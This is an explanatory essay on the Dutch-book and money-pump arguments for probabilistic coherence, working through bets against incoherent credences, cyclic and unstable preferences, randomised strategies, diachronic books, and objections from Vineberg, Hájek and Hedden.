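# Does inconsistent behaviour protect against exploitation? The Dutch-book argument applied to people and agents

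## What counts as inconsistency and as exploitation

According to the Dutch-book argument, a rational person's degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability. The main premise is that anyone whose beliefs break those laws will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that together lose money however things turn out. A companion argument concerns preferences. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can fall victim to a money pump, a series of trades in which she pays to end up with something she could have kept for free. In *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, Rabinowicz (2014) traces the general idea to Frank Ramsey, who warned that a cunning bettor could make a book against anyone whose beliefs break the laws of probability, and that the victim "would then stand to lose in any event".

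On this view, inconsistency is dangerous. An opposite and fairly natural view is that a person whose choices nobody can predict must be hard to exploit.

Readers of LessWrong, an internet forum about rationality, argued over this in the comments on *Raising the Sanity Waterline*, a post of 12 March 2009 about teaching general habits of sound reasoning. One said that nobody can argue a person into caring about consistency. A persuader can only trigger some motive, and finding the right one takes a detailed model of that person's mind. Another reader asked whether people who want to be hard to manipulate should therefore be irrational and inconsistent. One reply said that anyone who tried this would end up irrational in regular ways, the ones psychologists have catalogued as cognitive biases, and so would be unusually easy to manipulate. A further reply agreed that inconsistency makes a person's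 motives harder to anticipate, but said that it has very large drawbacks and that keeping one's motives secret is the better defence.

These commenters were probably talking about different things. Someone who answers the same question differently every day is inconsistent, and so is someone who overrates the same risks in the same way all his life, but only the first is hard to predict. We need a few definitions to say which of them can be exploited, and how.

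### Credences, prices and utilities

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, given as a number from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.7 in rain tomorrow thinks rain fairly likely, and someone with a credence of 1 is certain of it. Credences are coherent when they satisfy the axioms of probability. These require that no credence is below 0, that a proposition that must be true has a credence of 1, and that when two propositions cannot both be true, the credence that either is true equals the sum of their separate credences. So a person's credences in rain and in no rain must add up to 1.

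The expected value of a gamble is the average of its possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. If someone has a credence of 0.7 in rain, a ticket that pays 100 euros if it rains and nothing otherwise has an expected value for them of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70 euros.

Seventy euros is then also the price at which she should be equally happy to buy or sell the ticket. Rabinowicz calls a bet fair for an agent when she will take either side. If the price is C and the ticket pays S, her betting quotient is C/S, here 70/100 = 0.7. The expected gain at that price is zero whether she buys (0.7 × 100 − 70 = 0) or sells (70 − 0.7 × 100 = 0), so the quotient matches her credence. The Dutch-book argument depends on this match because a bookmaker has access only to the prices people will accept, not to their beliefs.

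The match is less secure than it looks. The explanation just given (she takes either side because both have an expected gain of zero) assumes an agent who reasons with proper probabilities, but the argument concerns agents who don't have them. Rabinowicz acknowledges this difficulty and sets it aside. He does point out that the argument requires only that people bet in line with their beliefs, not the stronger claim that a belief is a disposition to bet.

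A second complication is that money is a poor measure of what people care about when the sums are large. Rabinowicz finds this observation in Kant, who noted that a man may be confident enough in an opinion to bet one ducat on it but not ten. The usual explanation is that each further ducat won matters less than each further ducat lost. Decision theorists handle this with a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome so that the agent always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. Expected utility is calculated like expected value, with utilities in place of sums of money.

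Suppose a woman has 10,000 euros and her utility is the square root of her wealth. Someone offers to bet her double or nothing for all of it on a fair coin toss. Her expected gain in money is zero, but her expected utility would fall from 100 to about 71, the average of about 141 after a win and 0 after a loss, so she turns the offer down. If she stakes only 10 euros, her expected utility falls by about 0.00001, and she hardly cares. This is why Rabinowicz defends betting quotients only for moderate amounts, where utility rises roughly in proportion to money.

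### Four things that go by the name of inconsistency

The Dutch-book argument applies most directly to a person with incoherent credences. Suppose a man is planning a barbecue for Saturday. When he thinks about the guests, he is 60 per cent confident that the day will stay dry, but when he thinks about his leaking gutter, he is 60 per cent confident that it will rain. Each judgement seems sensible while he is making it, but together they add up to 120 per cent, and the probability axioms require 100. He need not be erratic to be incoherent, since he might give the same two figures every week for a year.

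Cyclic preferences can come from a rule that sounds reasonable. For example, a tenant compares three flats on rent, size and commute, and in any pair she prefers the flat that is better on two of the three.

| | Rent | Size | Commute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat A | best | middle | worst |
| Flat B | middle | worst | best |
| Flat C | worst | best | middle |

Suppose a tenant compares flats two at a time and prefers the one that is better on at least two of rent, size and commute. She prefers A to B for its rent and size, B to C for its rent and commute, and C to A for its size and commute. No utility function can describe her preferences, since A would need a higher number than B, B a higher number than C, and C a higher number than A. Her choices are still easy to predict, because anyone who knows her rule can work out which flat she will choose from any pair.

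Unstable preferences change over time without new information. In the evening, a man sets his alarm for six because he would rather run than sleep. At six, he would rather sleep than run, though he has learned nothing new. If he had looked out of the window and seen ice, his change of mind would be ordinary learning, not inconsistency. His preferences may be consistent at any one moment, but his evening preferences conflict with his morning ones. An outsider can foresee such a change in some cases, as the man's wife presumably can here.

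Actions can also vary by chance under a fixed plan. Suppose a shopkeeper rolls a die as each customer leaves and searches the customer's bag if she rolls a six. She is following a randomised strategy (also called a "mixed strategy" in game theory), which is a plan to choose among actions with set probabilities, in her case 1/6 for searching and 5/6 for not searching. She may well look capricious to her customers, because she might search a regular on Monday and let a stranger past on Tuesday when nothing about either of them explains the difference.

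Yet she can be fully coherent. Coherence is a constraint on credences and preferences, and hers need not change at any point. Before each roll her credence that she will search is 1/6 and her credence that she will not is 5/6, which add up to 1. Her preferences stay put as well: she wants less theft and fewer offended customers, on Monday as on Tuesday. Nor does rolling the die stop her from maximising expected utility. If she searches with probability p, the expected utility of the plan is an average of the two actions in it:

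EU(plan) = p × EU(search) + (1 − p) × EU(wave through)

Suppose her utility is measured in euros, a search loses her 1 euro in goodwill, searching a thief recovers 20 euros' worth of goods, and she thinks one customer in twenty is a thief. Compared with waving people through, searching then gains her 20/20 − 1 = 0 euros on average. Any mixture of the two has the same average result, so she loses nothing on average by letting the die decide.

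The formula implies that when one of the two actions is better than the other, rolling a die to choose between them does worse on average than taking the better one. A shopkeeper who took the thieves' behaviour as given would therefore do best to take the better action every time. She has a positive reason to roll the die only when thieves adapt to her habits, for instance by staying away on the days when she always searches. In that case the share of thieves among her customers depends on which plan she follows, and she may strictly prefer the plan that uses the die.

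So coherence and predictability can come apart in both directions. The man with the barbecue is incoherent and predictable, the shopkeeper coherent and unpredictable.

### Certain losses, expected losses and being outguessed

"Exploitation" is about as loose a word as "inconsistency", but in the Dutch-book argument it means a certain loss. The man with the barbecue will pay 60 euros for a ticket that pays 100 if it rains, and 60 euros for a ticket that pays 100 if it stays dry. If he buys both, he pays 120 euros, collects 100 and loses 20 whatever the weather. The bookmaker who sells him the tickets needs no opinion about the weather. Rabinowicz makes it part of the set-up that the exploiter knows no more than the agent does.

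An expected loss is a loss on average. A roulette player who puts 10 euros on red, at a wheel with 18 red pockets out of 37, wins 10 euros with probability 18/37 and loses 10 with probability 19/37. His expected loss is about 27 cents, though he wins almost half the time. Coherence offers no general protection against losses of this kind. Suppose the woman with a credence of 0.7 in rain buys her 70-euro ticket from a meteorologist who has good grounds for putting the chance of rain at 0.4. By the meteorologist's figures she loses 30 euros on average, but by her own the price is fair, and she has broken no axiom of probability. She lacks information, which is a different defect from incoherence. An expected loss depends on whose probabilities are used to calculate it, whereas the 20-euro loss on the barbecue tickets is certain whatever probabilities are used.

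A person can also lose because a rival predicts what she will do. A footballer who takes every penalty to the left gives the goalkeeper a large advantage, even though he may have excellent credences and stable preferences. He is not certain to lose, because the goalkeeper can still miss the ball, but he scores less often than he would if he mixed his shots. Unpredictability helps most clearly in this setting, and the LessWrong commenter who granted that inconsistency makes a person harder to anticipate seems to have had something like it in mind. But it is a poor guide to the bookmaker's case, where the victim's problem is a pair of prices that are inconsistent with each other.

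### What an exploiter needs

An exploiter is anyone who gains at an agent's expense by using how the agent tends to choose. Exploitation requires four conditions.

An exploiter needs to know either the agent's dispositions or her current prices, and the difference matters because erratic behaviour makes her harder to forecast. The goalkeeper depends on a forecast because he often has to commit himself before he sees where the ball is going. A bookmaker who hears the price before he trades doesn't need one. If the man with the barbecue says 60 and 60 today, it doesn't matter that he said 45 and 55 last week. Persuaders are perhaps closer to the goalkeeper. When someone on LessWrong asked how manipulable determinedly irrational people are in practice, one answer was that it varied a good deal, depending on what one wanted them to do and how well one understood the pattern in their irrationality.

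The exploiter also needs to be able to make offers. He has to write the rain tickets, bring both to the man with the barbecue, and be free to sell when the man's prices are too high and buy when they are too low. Many people must have credences that don't add up to 1 and never meet anyone who can do this.

An agent can be exploited only if she accepts the offers, and Rabinowicz adds that she must consider them one at a time. Anyone who can do sums will refuse to pay 120 euros for a package that is certain to return 100. The man with the barbecue loses money because he judges the rain ticket and the dry ticket separately. Rabinowicz calls such an agent disunified, and he maintains that the standard set-ups, including money pumps, all rely on disunity. An agent can fairly easily consider offers jointly when they arrive together. If they arrive over months, she would have to decide today how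 to answer later offers, and she may lack the self-control to keep to that decision.

Finally, the agent must either fail to notice what is happening or notice and carry on. Noticing doesn't help when two bets are offered at once, because the man has bought both tickets before there is any loss to notice. A series of trades leaves more time. After paying three fees to move from flat C to B, from B to A and from A back to C, the tenant with cyclic preferences may well refuse to deal with that letting agent again. This protects her from him, but it helps less if a dozen letting agents each get one fee out of her over the years without arousing her suspicion. If she learns to refuse such swaps from everybody, she keeps her cyclic preferences only in a thin sense, since she now behaves in the market much like someone who never had them.

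## How incoherent beliefs can be turned into a certain loss

The man with the barbecue loses money because his prices for two tickets add up to more than the tickets can pay. The Dutch-book theorem generalises his case. If an agent's betting quotients violate any axiom of probability, a bookmaker can combine bets at those quotients so that she loses money whatever happens. The theorem is a mathematical result about prices, and it applies to beliefs only if the agent's credences match her betting quotients. It does not establish whether someone open to such a loss is irrational.

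### Bets at the agent's own prices

The usual proof uses a simple form of bet from Bruno de Finetti's *La prévision* (1937). The agent names a betting quotient q for a proposition H. For a stake S, she pays qS and receives S if H is true and nothing if H is false. Her net result is S − qS if H is true and −qS if it is false. With q = 0.3 and a stake of 1 euro, she pays 30 cents and ends up 70 cents ahead if H is true and 30 cents behind if it is false.

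The bookmaker picks S after she has named q. He may make S negative, which reverses the bet, so that she receives the 30 cents and owes him a euro if H is true. Gillies, in the textbook chapter *The subjective theory*, explains the reason for this rule with the example of a share dealer. A dealer who knows that his customer wants to sell has a reason to quote less than he thinks the shares are worth, and more if he knows that she wants to buy. If he must name a single price without knowing which she wants, he does best to quote his honest valuation. Real dealers avoid the problem by quoting separate prices for buying and selling. The proof depends on the agent in the theorem not having this option.

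### The axioms one at a time

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* shows, for each probability axiom, how to construct a set of bets that guarantees a loss for someone whose beliefs violate it. Here, each bet is a ticket that pays 1 euro if its proposition is true.

The first axiom rules out credences below 0. Suppose a woman's quotient for H is −0.10. The bookmaker buys a ticket on H from her at that price, so she pays him 10 cents to take it and owes him a euro if H is true. She loses 10 cents if H is false and 1.10 euros if it is true.

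The second axiom gives a credence of 1 to anything that must be true, such as "it will rain tomorrow or it won't". If her quotient for this is 0.90, the bookmaker buys the ticket from her for 90 cents and collects a euro, so she loses 10 cents. If it is 1.10, he sells her the ticket for 1.10 euros and pays her one euro, so she again loses 10 cents.

Suppose a weather station records each day as exactly one of rain, snow or dry. A woman has a credence of 0.3 in rain, 0.3 in snow and 0.5 in "rain or snow", but the addition axiom requires the last to be 0.6. The bookmaker sells her a rain ticket and a snow ticket at 30 cents each and buys a "rain or snow" ticket from her for 50 cents.

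| | Rain ticket (bought) | Snow ticket (bought) | "Rain or snow" ticket (sold) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | +0.70 | −0.30 | −0.50 | −0.10 |
| Snow | −0.30 | +0.70 | −0.50 | −0.10 |
| Dry | −0.30 | −0.30 | +0.50 | −0.10 |

The payouts always cancel, because whenever she collects a euro on rain or on snow, she owes a euro on "rain or snow". She has paid 60 cents and received 50, so she loses 10 cents whatever the weather. If she had priced "rain or snow" at 0.70, the bookmaker would have made the same three trades in the opposite direction. In either case, her loss equals the difference between her price for "rain or snow" and the sum of her prices for rain and for snow.

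The bookmaker has to be right about which outcomes can occur together. If the station recorded both rain and snow on a day of sleet, the bettor would collect 2 euros, owe 1, and finish 90 cents ahead.

William Talbott's 2008 supplement to the same encyclopedia's article on Bayesian epistemology, also titled *Dutch Book Arguments*, gives an even simpler example. An agent has a credence of 0.51 in a claim and 0.51 in its negation. A bookmaker sells her a one-dollar ticket on each for a total of 1.02 dollars. Exactly one ticket pays, so she loses 2 cents, or 2 dollars if the tickets are for 100 dollars. The loss doesn't depend on what the claim is about or how she prices a ticket on "the claim or its negation". Whatever price she sets for that ticket, she breaks at least one axiom, because the second axiom requires 1 dollar and the addition axiom requires 1.02.

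Gillies gives the general formula. Take any list of events of which exactly one must happen, and let the agent's quotients for them be q₁ to qₙ. If the bookmaker sets the same stake S on all of them, he gains

S × (q₁ + … + qₙ − 1)

whichever event occurs. Someone who gives each of four runners a 30 per cent chance of winning a race therefore loses 20 cents per euro of stake. When the quotients add up to less than 1, the bookmaker makes S negative, and again gains.

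The formula also shows how setting separate buying and selling prices, as a dealer does, would protect Talbott's agent. Suppose she would buy either ticket for at most 48 cents and sell either for at least 54. A bookmaker who sells her both tickets takes in at most 96 cents and pays out a dollar, and one who buys both from her pays at least $1.08 and collects a dollar, so he loses money on either trade.

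De Finetti also allowed bets that are off unless some condition holds, and these call for one more law. Suppose a woman supports a football team with an injured striker. She will pay 60 cents for a ticket that returns a euro if the team wins, on the understanding that she gets her 60 cents back if the striker doesn't play. Her conditional betting quotient for a win, given that he plays, is then 0.6. (Ramsey remarked that people often made such bets in the eighteenth century.) Many textbooks simply define the probability of a win given that he plays as the probability that he plays and they win, divided by the probability that he plays. If we treat it as the price of a conditional ticket, we have to prove that it fits the other two numbers. The law to prove is

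q(he plays and they win) = q(they win, given that he plays) × q(he plays)

Suppose her quotient for the striker playing is 0.5. By the law, her quotient for "he plays and they win" should be 0.30, but she puts it at 0.40. The bookmaker sells her a ticket on "he plays and they win" for 40 cents. He also buys two tickets from her: a conditional ticket on a win for 60 cents, and a ticket that pays 60 cents if the striker plays, for 30 cents. If the striker stays on the bench, she refunds the 60 cents for the conditional ticket. She has then paid 40 cents and kept 30, so she loses 10 cents. If he plays, the two tickets on a win cancel, since she holds one and has sold the other. She has taken in 90 cents, paid 40 and owes 60, so she again loses 10 cents, whether or not the team wins.

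### The proof as geometry

These recipes deal with one violation at a time, but a person's prices may break several rules at once. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments*, a post on the blog M-Phi, gives a geometric proof that covers all the violations together for any finite list of propositions. The post credits the proof to de Finetti.

We list the agent's credences in order and treat the list as a point in space. The woman with the weather tickets has credence 0.3 in rain, 0.3 in snow and 0.5 in "rain or snow", so her point is (0.3, 0.3, 0.5). Each possible outcome is also a point, with a 1 for every true proposition and a 0 for every false one. Rain gives (1, 0, 1), snow gives (0, 1, 1) and a dry day gives (0, 0, 0).

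Coherent credences are exactly the weighted averages of these points. For example, someone who divides her confidence as 20 per cent rain, 30 per cent snow and 50 per cent dry is at

0.2 × (1, 0, 1) + 0.3 × (0, 1, 1) + 0.5 × (0, 0, 0) = (0.2, 0.3, 0.5)

and every other way of dividing up 100 per cent gives another such point. Together they fill a flat triangle with rain, snow and dry at its corners. The woman's own point lies a little way off the triangle.

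The point on the triangle nearest to her credences is about (0.267, 0.267, 0.533). Her credences are 0.033 higher than this for rain, 0.033 higher for snow and 0.033 lower for "rain or snow". The bookmaker can use these differences as his stakes, so he should sell her equal amounts of the rain and snow tickets and buy the same amount of the "rain or snow" ticket from her. Multiplying the stakes by thirty gives the trades in the table. For Talbott's agent at (0.51, 0.51), the coherent points form a line from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The nearest is (0.5, 0.5), so the bookmaker should sell her equal amounts of both tickets.

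To see why this always works, let c be the agent's point, c* the nearest coherent point and w the point for the way things actually turn out. The stakes are S = c − c*. If we add up the prices of the tickets one by one, the whole set costs S·c and pays S·w, where the dot means "multiply the matching entries and add the results". Her net result is then

S·(w − c) = S·(w − c*) − S·S

The last term, S·S, is a sum of squares, so it is greater than zero whenever she is incoherent. The term S·(w − c*) can't be positive. If it were, the directions from c* to w and from c* to c would form an acute angle, so a short step from c* towards w would bring us closer to c. That step would stay inside the coherent set, because any point between two weighted averages is itself a weighted average. This contradicts the choice of c* as the closest point in the set to c. So she loses at least S·S however things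 turn out.

The adding up of prices is where the proof relies on what Rabinowicz calls disunity, since the agent judges each ticket separately.

### What coherence protects against

If an agent's betting quotients obey the probability axioms, no set of bets at those quotients guarantees her a loss. Kemeny and Lehman independently proved this converse theorem in 1955, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. It matters because the Dutch-book theorem would be a poor argument for coherence if coherent people ran the same risk.

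Gillies proves it by taking an average. Suppose a woman is coherent, with credences of 0.2 in rain, 0.3 in snow and 0.5 in a dry day. By her own probabilities, each ticket at her price has an expected gain of zero, and so does any collection of such tickets. Her results on a rainy, a snowy and a dry day, weighted by 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, must therefore add up to zero. If she lost money in all three kinds of weather, the sum would be negative, so she doesn't lose in at least one of them.

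This guarantee applies only to bets at her own prices. A coherent person who pays 80 cents for a ticket she values at 70, whether from carelessness or because she likes the seller, can still end up with a certain loss.

Kemeny and Lehman restricted the bets to a finite number. This restriction matters in a lottery that draws one positive whole number, with no number favoured. A person might have a credence of 0 in each number and a credence of 1 that some number will come up. Her credences obey the axioms as stated so far, since any finite collection of numbers also gets 0. Yet if a bookmaker could get a ticket from her on every number for nothing, each paying a euro if its number is drawn, she would be sure to lose a euro. Ruling this out requires countable additivity, a stronger addition axiom that covers infinite lists. De Finetti rejected that axiom, partly because it rules out treating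 all whole numbers as equally likely. The threat is purely theoretical in any case, because nobody can place and settle infinitely many bets.

The result also depends on which propositions the axioms require a person to be certain of. If they require a credence of 1 only in the truths of elementary logic, she can obey them and still doubt that nothing is both red and green all over. A bookmaker can then buy a ticket on this truth from her for less than a euro and be sure of a profit. To avoid this, we can strengthen the axiom to cover all necessary truths, or count a loss as "certain" only if a bookmaker could inflict it by following a mechanical formula.

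Finally, a coherent agent can still accept bets that might lose and cannot win. Someone with a credence of 1 that it won't snow considers one euro a fair price for a ticket that pays one euro if it doesn't snow. She breaks even if it doesn't snow and loses a euro if it does. This isn't a Dutch book, because she doesn't lose in every outcome. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* includes a stronger converse that would exclude such bets too, but it holds only if the agent gives every possible outcome a credence above 0.

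### Bets before and after learning something

So far the agent's prices have stayed fixed. The philosopher David Lewis devised a Dutch book against people whose credences are coherent at every moment but who plan to revise them in the wrong way. Teller first reported the argument in 1973.

Lewis defended conditionalisation, the rule that a person who learns E, and nothing more, should give H the credence that she previously gave it on the condition that E is true. Suppose the football supporter now has coherent credences of 0.5 that the striker will play and 0.6 that the team will win if he does. By the rule, she should have a credence of 0.6 in a win once she sees his name on the team sheet. But she plans to drop to 0.5, perhaps because she always loses heart just before kick-off and has come to expect it.

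Before the team sheet comes out, the bookmaker sells her a conditional ticket on a win for 60 cents. He also sells her, for 5 cents, a ticket that pays 10 cents if the striker plays. Both prices are fair by her current credences. If the striker plays, the bookmaker buys back the ticket on a win for 50 cents, which is fair by her new credences.

| | Conditional ticket bought at 0.60 | Same ticket sold back at 0.50 | 5-cent ticket on the striker | Total |
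|---|---|---|---|---|
| He plays, they win | +0.40 | −0.50 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| He plays, they don't win | −0.60 | +0.50 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| He doesn't play | 0 | no trade | −0.05 | −0.05 |

She buys at 60 cents and sells at 50, so she loses 10 cents, but only if the striker plays. The small ticket spreads that loss over both cases. In general, she loses the difference between her conditional credence and her planned credence, multiplied by her credence in E. Here that is (0.6 − 0.5) × 0.5 = 0.05, or 5 cents.

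According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis's own version has four bets rather than three, because he built the conditional ticket out of two ordinary ones. In the football case, the bookmaker would sell her two tickets for 30 cents each. One pays a euro if the striker plays and the team wins, and the other pays 60 cents if the striker doesn't play. Together they cost 60 cents and pay exactly what the conditional ticket pays.

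In a simpler version of the trades, she buys a ticket that pays a euro if he plays and they win, and sells one that pays 50 cents if he plays. By her present credences, the ticket she buys is worth 30 cents and the one she sells is worth 25, so she will pay a net 5 cents for the pair. But she plans to value the pair at nothing tomorrow, whatever she learns. If he doesn't play, neither ticket pays anything. If he plays, she will value the ticket on a win at 50 cents and owe 50 cents on the other. In geometric terms, her present credences are not a weighted average of the credences she plans to have later, and *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* uses this to prove the general result with planned credences in place of truth assignments.

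A plan to overreact is just as costly. In Talbott's example, a man has a credence of 0.2 in a claim T and 0.5 in a claim S given T, but plans to raise his credence in S to 0.6 if he learns T. The bookmaker buys a conditional ticket on S from him for 50 cents and sells it back for 60 if T turns out true. A small ticket on T spreads the loss, so the man loses 2 cents per dollar of stake whether or not T is true.

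All of this depends on the bookmaker knowing the supporter's plan before he makes his first trade. Suppose he has sold her the conditional ticket for 60 cents, and when the team sheet comes out she is unexpectedly elated and puts a win at 0.7. He must either buy the ticket back at a loss or leave the bet running and hope that the team doesn't win. Bas van Fraassen pointed out in 1989 that a bookmaker has no guaranteed profit against someone who violates Lewis's rule without committing in advance to a particular way of violating it. Unpredictability protects the supporter from a certain loss because the bookmaker must trade both before and after her credence changes. It would not protect the woman with the weather tickets, who names all her prices at once. If the supporter has a definite credence that she will carry out her plan, the bookmaker can in some cases add a side bet that pays him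 if she doesn't.

Conditionalisation protects people from a Dutch book only when no two of the things they might learn can be true together. Brian Skyrms proved a converse theorem for people who conditionalise, but the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow showed in 2019 that they can be exploited when this condition isn't met. For example, a friend rolls a die out of sight and will announce either "four or less" or "three or more", whichever is true, choosing freely if both are. A listener starts with a credence of 1/3 that the die shows a three or a four. If she hears "four or less" and conditionalises on just that, her credence rises to 1/2, because two of the four remaining numbers fit. The same happens if she hears "three or more". So a bookmaker can buy a ticket from her that pays $1 on "three or four" for 33 cents, wait for either announcement, and sell it back to her for 50.

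I think most people would say her mistake is to treat the announcement as evidence only about the die, when it is also evidence about which true statement her friend picked. If he tosses a coin to choose when both announcements are true, he will announce "four or less" on half of all rolls, and the die will show a three or a four on a third of those, so her credence should have stayed at 1/3.

### What Ramsey and de Finetti claimed

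Frank Ramsey and de Finetti reached these ideas separately. Ramsey wrote *Truth and Probability* in 1926 and read a large part of it to a philosophy club in Cambridge, but it was not published until 1931, after he had died at 26. De Finetti had a complete account by April 1928 and published first, in 1930. *La prévision*, his fullest early account, began as a series of lectures in Paris in 1935, according to Galavotti in *The notion of subjective probability*. Gillies finds no sign that Ramsey ever heard of de Finetti, or that de Finetti read Ramsey until after 1937.

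Ramsey held that the degree of a belief is, roughly, how far we are prepared to act on it. He thought betting a sound way to measure this because we are always betting in a sense. When we go to the station, for example, we bet that a train will run. For his main result, he laid down axioms for rational preferences among options, with outcomes measured in utility rather than money, and argued that anyone who satisfies them has degrees of belief that obey the laws of probability. A person who broke those laws would choose differently depending on the form her options took, which Ramsey thought absurd. The woman with the weather tickets does this, since she will pay 60 cents for cover against rain or snow if it comes as two tickets but only 50 cents if it comes as one. Ramsey mentioned exploitation by a cunning bettor only in passing, as a further consequence of breaking the laws.

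De Finetti identified a person's degree of belief with her betting quotient, and in his early work the bets were for small sums of money. He called her quotients coherent if no one could choose stakes that made her lose whatever happened. The laws of probability follow from coherence alone. Beyond that, he left people free to disagree, even on the same evidence. He used to ask his students for betting quotients on Italian football matches, and he invited the porter to join in. The porter knew more about football than anyone else there and nearly always did best.

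De Finetti later accepted measuring stakes in utility, and in a 1981 paper, one of his last, he gave up defining probability through betting. He wrote that betting, strictly speaking, belongs to the theory of games. He preferred scoring rules, which reward a forecaster according to how close her stated probabilities come to what happens.

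## Whether a possible certain loss shows that incoherence is irrational

Anyone who wants to conclude from the Dutch-book theorem that incoherent credences are irrational has to add some claims about beliefs and about rationality. In full, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Credences fix which bets are acceptable. Someone with a credence of 0.7 in rain should be willing to take either side of a bet on rain at a betting quotient of 0.7.
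2. If a person's credences are incoherent, there is a set of bets, each acceptable to her, that together lose money however things turn out.
3. Being open to such a loss is a defect of rationality.
4. If her credences are coherent, no set of acceptable bets has this result.

Therefore, incoherent credences are irrational.

Given the first premise, the second follows from the theorem and the fourth from its converse. Presentations of the argument often leave out the fourth. Alan Hájek (2009), in a survey also titled *Dutch Book Arguments*, compares this omission to telling people to obey the laws of probability because everyone who breaks them will eventually die, when everyone who obeys them will die too. He adds that the argument concerns an ideal reasoner who sees every logical consequence of her beliefs, so it isn't a criticism of ordinary people.

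Most of the controversy is about whether credences determine which bets are acceptable, and why a loss that may never happen should count against someone's rationality.

### Refusing to bet

Nobody has to bet, so the man with the barbecue can be 60 per cent confident of rain and 60 per cent confident of a dry day, and still keep his money by declining every ticket. In a LessWrong discussion of *Dutch Books and Decision Theory*, someone objected that a rational person wouldn't bet at exactly her own price, because the expected gain is zero and the bet presumably takes some trouble to arrange. The reply was to ask which side that person would take if she had to take one.

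Jackson and Pargetter based a version of the argument on this idea in 1976. A person must announce her betting quotients and then accept bets at those prices, while an opponent chooses the size of the bets and which side she takes. They argued that incoherence is irrational in this situation and then extended the verdict to every other situation. Susan Vineberg, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Dutch books, thinks that this fails at the first step. The opponent might be friendly and choose the side that makes her money. If he does want her money and she can't walk away, she should announce coherent prices, but that doesn't give her a reason to change her beliefs. The barbecue man, for example, could announce 50 and 50 and go on believing 60 and 60.

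Even people who like betting may have prices that differ from their credences. De Finetti kept the stakes small to avoid the trouble with large sums, but Ramsey had already noticed that people don't bother with very small ones. There may be a range of stakes in between where money measures credences well enough. Timing also matters, because the buyer of a ticket pays now and may collect later, while the seller has the use of the money in the meantime. There may therefore be no price at which someone is indifferent between buying and selling.

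The offer can also change what she believes. The 2018 post *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument* gives the example of a bet that she won't buy any bets today. In Hájek's example, a man is confident that Labour will win the election and that his wife is in a good mood, but she hates him betting on politics. Once he has bought the bet on Labour, he should pay less for the bet on her mood.

### The bus fare

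Most Dutch books need more than one bet, and the argument assumes what philosophers call the package principle, that a set of bets is worth the sum of what the bets are worth separately. Vineberg's counterexample is a person who has 4 dollars and needs 2 of them for the bus home, and who can therefore afford to lose one 2-dollar bet but not two.

Suppose she would like a newspaper for the ride, which costs 3 dollars. She can buy tickets at 2 dollars each, and each ticket pays 4 dollars if its own fair coin lands heads. The ride is worth 10 units of utility to her and the newspaper 1, and she doesn't care about leftover money.

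| | Chance of riding home | Chance of a newspaper | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ticket | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| One ticket | 1 | 1/2 | 10.5 |
| Two tickets | 3/4 | 1/4 | 7.75 |

If she buys one ticket and loses, she still has her fare, but if she buys two and loses both, she has to walk. So she would willingly buy either ticket alone but not both, and nothing is wrong with her credences or her reasoning.

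The usual reply is to settle the bets in utility. If a winning ticket paid 1 unit of utility, whatever else had happened, holding the first ticket wouldn't change what the second was worth to her. But nobody sells such tickets, and we would first need a way to measure utility. The standard method uses a representation theorem, which proves that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms chooses as if she were maximising expected utility with coherent credences. As Hájek points out, someone who accepts those axioms already has an argument for coherence and hardly needs the Dutch book.

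The package principle can also fail when payoffs are measured in utility. Hájek retells a story by Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve may eat as many as she likes, but if she eats infinitely many, God expels her from the Garden. One more piece never turns a finite number into an infinite one, so she is better off eating each piece, whatever she does about the others. If she follows this reasoning for every piece, she eats infinitely many and is expelled. This is a problem for Dutch books that need infinitely many bets, such as the one for countable additivity, but not for the weather tickets.

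The package principle seems reasonable for small bets. The bus passenger has a reason to value two tickets at less than the sum of their separate prices, because she might have to walk home. The woman with the weather tickets is betting a few cents and has no such reason.

### Does the first premise assume the conclusion?

The first premise of the Dutch-book argument is that a person would pay her credence times the stake for a ticket. In *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, Brian Hedden (2012) objects that even someone who cares only about money and always maximises expected value would do so only if her credences in a proposition and its negation add up to 1, a condition he calls Negation Coherence. Since that condition is part of what the argument is supposed to prove, the argument is partly circular.

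The barbecue man is a good example. He is thinking of paying 60 euros for a ticket that pays 100 if it rains. He would gain 40 euros if it rained and lose 60 if it didn't, and he has a credence of 0.6 in each, so the expected value is

0.6 × 40 − 0.6 × 60 = −12 euros

By his own lights, this is a bad bet. The price at which he breaks even is 50 euros, and the same goes for the ticket on a dry day. At these prices the two tickets cost 100 euros and pay 100, so there is no certain loss. In general, Hedden's formula for the betting quotient on a proposition A is

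q(A) = cr(A) / (cr(A) + cr(not A))

where cr(A) is the person's credence in A. Unless her credence in A is 0, the formula gives back that credence only when the bottom line equals 1.

On this account, some incoherent people are safe from all Dutch books. Hedden proves this with three possible worlds, which we can take to be the three kinds of weather the weather station records.

| Proposition | Credence | Betting quotient |
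|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.7 | 1 |
| Rain or snow | 0 | 0 |
| Rain | 0 | 0 |
| Snow or dry | 0.8 | 1 |
| Snow | 0 | 0 |
| Rain or dry | 0.8 | 1 |
| Rain, snow or dry | 0.9 | 1 |
| None of the three | 0 | 0 |

These credences break two axioms. The station must record one of the three kinds of weather, so the credence of 0.9 should be 1, and the credences in rain and in dry add up to 0.7 rather than 0.8. But suppose a bookmaker wants to sell this person a bet that loses money on a dry day. She has some confidence in every proposition that would be true on a dry day and none in its negation, so nothing she might win can make up for the loss in her calculation, and she refuses. If none of the bets she accepts loses on a dry day, no set of them can lose in all weathers. (The example works only because she has no credences below 0. Hedden shows that a person with a negative credence is always open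 to a Dutch book.)

A defender can reply that a credence just is a betting quotient, as de Finetti held. Hedden accepts that this would answer his objection, but he sees no reason to give betting a special role when credences also guide, through expected utility, everything else we do.

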